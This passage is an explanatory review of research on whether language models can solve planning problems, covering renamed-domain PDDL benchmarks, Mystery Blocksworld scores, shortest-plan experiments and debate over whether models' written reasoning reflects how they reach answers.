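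Each prompt contained the task in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had no tools and one attempt per task, and VAL checked their plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. For the renamed version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, predicate and object with a random string. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

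| System | Ordinary names | Random names | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 100% |
| LAMA (widely used classical planner) | 204 | 204 | 100% |

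On Blocksworld alone, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 45 tasks with random names and 35 with ordinary ones, while no classical planner solved more than 29. With one attempt per task, small differences like the one between 35 and 39 may be due to chance. GPT-4 lost nearly all of its score when the names changed, and the change since then is much too large to be due to chance.

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. If errors are independent, a model needs about 99.65% accuracy per action to have an even chance of getting 200 actions right. By the same calculation, o1-preview's accuracy per action had been about 90% on short problems with deceptive names.

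The totals combine very different results across domains. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners on its way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts. LAMA solved only 15. Each spanner works once and the agent cannot go back, so the simple rule of picking up every spanner before moving on is enough. LAMA has trouble because it ignores delete effects when estimating the distance to the goal, so its estimates don't account for spanners being used up.

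Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the planners in Sokoban, where it solved 14 renamed tasks and the best planner solved 22. The agent in Sokoban can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. The models did best on tasks that can be solved by repeating a short routine. In Blocksworld, too, Gemini's written reasoning often followed the simple method of putting every block on the table and then rebuilding.

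Random names also made Gemini 3.1 Pro write much more before answering. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it may have lost some of the 14 tasks because it ran out of tokens.

### Whether the models recognised the disguised domains

A model that recognizes a renamed puzzle could use methods it remembers for the original. In its working-out, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the renamed versions of Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (a delivery problem) and Floortile (robots painting a floor). It never identified Miconic, Spanner, Rovers (planetary exploration) or Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies).

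Recognizing the renamed domains does not explain the model's high score. If it did, renaming should have lowered the score much more in the domains the model never identified. The number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the other four. Each group lost seven tasks, a slightly smaller share in the domains it did not identify.

This comparison assumes that Gemini would have written down what it recognised. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google's interface returns only a summary of the model's reasoning. Gemini may therefore have identified more domains than Corrêa and colleagues could see.

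Even where Gemini recognised a domain, it still had to use the stated rules to match each random string to its role, as o1-preview did. The largest tasks also had hundreds of renamed objects to track.

### Scores on the original Mystery Blocksworld

The best models now solve most of PlanBench's own renamed problems. Ishay and Lee (2026) tested five models on 100 of them in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, and La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 50 in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Both teams ran each test three times and also tried a second setup, in which the model writes the rules in a formal notation and an outside solver finds the plan.

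| Model | Model alone | With a solver | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.3% | 13.7% | Ishay and Lee |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 96.7% | Ishay and Lee |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 79.7% | 81.7% | Ishay and Lee |
| o4-mini | 81.0% | 72.7% | Ishay and Lee |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 98.3% | Ishay and Lee |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3% | 100.0% | La Malfa and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 97.3% | La Malfa and colleagues |

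The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model. They differ mainly in that DeepSeek trained R1 to write out long reasoning before answering, and R1 solved nearly eight times as many problems. This kind of training, more than size, seems to account for the progress since GPT-4.

V3 hardly improved when a solver took over the search for a plan, so much of its difficulty must have been in stating the renamed rules correctly or in writing the solver's specialised language. GPT-5.4, by contrast, could describe the puzzle well enough for a solver to succeed every time, but it usually failed to find a plan on its own.

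GPT-5.4's 33.3% is surprisingly low for a recent model. Across the four PlanBench tasks that La Malfa and colleagues used, it averaged about 28% without a solver, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no written reasoning, a setting that OpenAI lets users choose.

The marking was also less reliable than PlanBench's. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with a reference plan, although a problem can have several valid plans. When GPT-5-mini marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score on renamed Blocksworld varied by six percentage points.

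Gemini 3 Flash's score of 97.0% leaves almost no room for improvement, but PlanBench's problems have been public for years and may have been in the model's training data. The study by Corrêa and colleagues is better evidence because it used new tasks, new names and a plan checker. Researchers developing new training methods still use Mystery Blocksworld. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), for example, includes it as one of four PlanBench domains.

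Some models still do much worse when names change. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues published their test of gradual renaming, which used Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model that Alibaba had released in 2024, before most companies trained models to reason at length. As the researchers renamed more predicates, the model went from solving 27 of 40 problems (67.5%) to solving 16 (40.0%). It attempted every problem but wrote more malformed or impossible actions.

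With only 40 problems, the true drop could be less than 10 percentage points or nearly 50. The problems were also easy, since none needed more than 12 steps. Debnath and colleagues describe renaming predicates, which would leave action names such as "stack" as clues. This may be why an older model did much better on fully renamed problems than GPT-4 had. The experiment shows that a model can depend heavily but not completely on names, but it has little bearing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 94% of its score on much harder tasks.

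### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but they say classical planners still have a "decisive advantage" when the plan has to be the shortest possible. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind report an exception for the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on one family of Blocksworld problems.

In these problems, a few target blocks sit in separate towers, and the goal is to stack them on one another. Every block on top of a target has to go to the table, which takes two actions. Each target after the first then takes two more, to pick it up and stack it. If *T* is the set of targets and *d*(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of target *b*, the shortest plan has

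*C* = Σ 2*d*(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

actions, where the sum runs over all the targets. In one 50-block problem, b3 had seven blocks on top of it and b16 had three, and the goal was to put b3 on b16. The shortest plan therefore has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues also disguised the problems more thoroughly than PlanBench does, by describing them as a graph of nodes and arrows. The table became a root node, the hand became a "transfer node" and unstacking a block became detaching a node from its parent. When they increased the number of targets, Gemini 3 Pro solved some ordinary problems with more than 100 targets. In the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently after 150.

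They write that Gemini tracked the shortest possible length with "near-perfect precision", but their detailed figures do not support this. In the series with up to 220 targets, Gemini found valid plans for about 58% of the ordinary problems and shortest plans for 21%. When each tower held two targets, it again solved about 58%, but found a shortest plan for just 10%. Its valid plans there were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

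A classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of these problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each. General search is also a poor fit for them, because the formula gives the length of the shortest plan immediately and a short program could write out the actions. Gemini's success suggests that it can find a good method for a problem with a simple structure, but it doesn't show that language models now match classical planners at finding shortest plans in general.

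### Whether the written working-out means what it says

Reasoning models owe much of their success to the text they write before answering. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues in the Arizona State group argue that this text need not describe how the model reached its answer, even when it resembles a person thinking aloud. One of their examples is DeepSeek-R1's answer to a renamed block problem, in which a great deal of hesitation and rechecking comes before a four-step plan.

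Pages of informal English are hard to check for logical errors, so the group turned to an artificial case. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. One model was trained on 500,000 mazes and their solutions. Another was also trained on the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, had taken to solve each maze. For a third, each maze was paired with A* steps from a different maze. The researchers then gave each model 1,000 new mazes and checked both the paths and any steps written before them.

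| Training text | Mazes solved | Solutions with valid A* steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Solutions and the right steps | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Solutions and steps from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing out steps first helped a great deal, even when the steps did not concern the maze being solved. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised the third model's score to 99.5%, though its steps were still never valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the steps in the training text, accuracy dipped. They suggest that a consistent pattern helps the model more than a meaningful one.

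These results show that sensible-looking steps don't prove a model did the reasoning they describe, but not that such steps are usually meaningless. The model trained on the right steps wrote valid ones before nearly all of its correct answers. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise that the figure was below 100%, but 100% is a very strict standard. The models were also tiny compared with current ones, at about 380 million parameters, and wrote in a fixed format.

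In the same experiment, the model trained on the right steps solved none of the mazes with open, cave-like layouts, although A* works on any layout. It had learned to imitate the algorithm on familiar mazes but could not apply it elsewhere. This result is less prominent than the experiment's main finding but more relevant to the original argument about renaming. GPT-4's failure on renamed problems looked similar, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results do not.

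Researchers also disagree about what the length of a model's working shows. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, which Bohnet and colleagues take as evidence that it worked through the problem one step at a time. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models also wrote more for harder mazes of the familiar type, but on unfamiliar types the length was unrelated to difficulty. Block towers are common in training text, so Gemini's steady rate on them is only weak evidence about how it reached its plans.

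Kambhampati and colleagues recommend judging a model's answer by checking the answer itself and ignoring the working-out. They cite their own study, in which users were more likely to accept wrong answers when they also saw the model's working-out. This advice is sensible, but it weakens one objection to the new scores, because the evidence that Gemini recognised Sokoban behind the random names comes entirely from its working-out, while the evidence that it solved the tasks comes from VAL.

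### Whether producing valid plans is enough

Kambhampati does not deny that the new models work, but in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026) he says they still perform approximate retrieval. He now places this "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He compares the working that models write out to mumbling words to jog one's memory. On this view, training on problems with checkable answers has given models more steps to imitate, and most of the time they have probably not learned the underlying algorithm.

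This claim is more cautious than the group's earlier one, and harder to test. The 2023 retrieval account implied that renaming would ruin a model's performance, and it did. Retrieval in the broader sense could be compatible with almost any score, unless its defenders say which problems a model relying on it should be unable to solve.

The argument that this is planning rests on the field's definition of a valid plan, which PlanBench also uses. Whether a plan is valid does not depend on how the solver found it. A system could pass a fixed test by memorising the answers, but Corrêa and colleagues ruled that out as far as they could by using new tasks and random names. They conclude that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling".

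Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that a language model, unlike a classical planner, still does not guarantee a valid plan and needs far more computing resources. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, whereas the planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. As with o1, guaranteed validity and efficiency are practical reasons to prefer a planner, but they cannot be requirements for planning itself, because people do not guarantee valid plans either.

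Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to argue about why. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, said in the same article that models should get the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them.

A model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail when conditions change, and renaming is only one way to change them. Corrêa and colleagues used new tasks and new names, but all eight of their domains came from a public competition, so the rules were not new. A model that had learned a method for each domain could do well under any renaming and still fail in a domain with newly invented rules.
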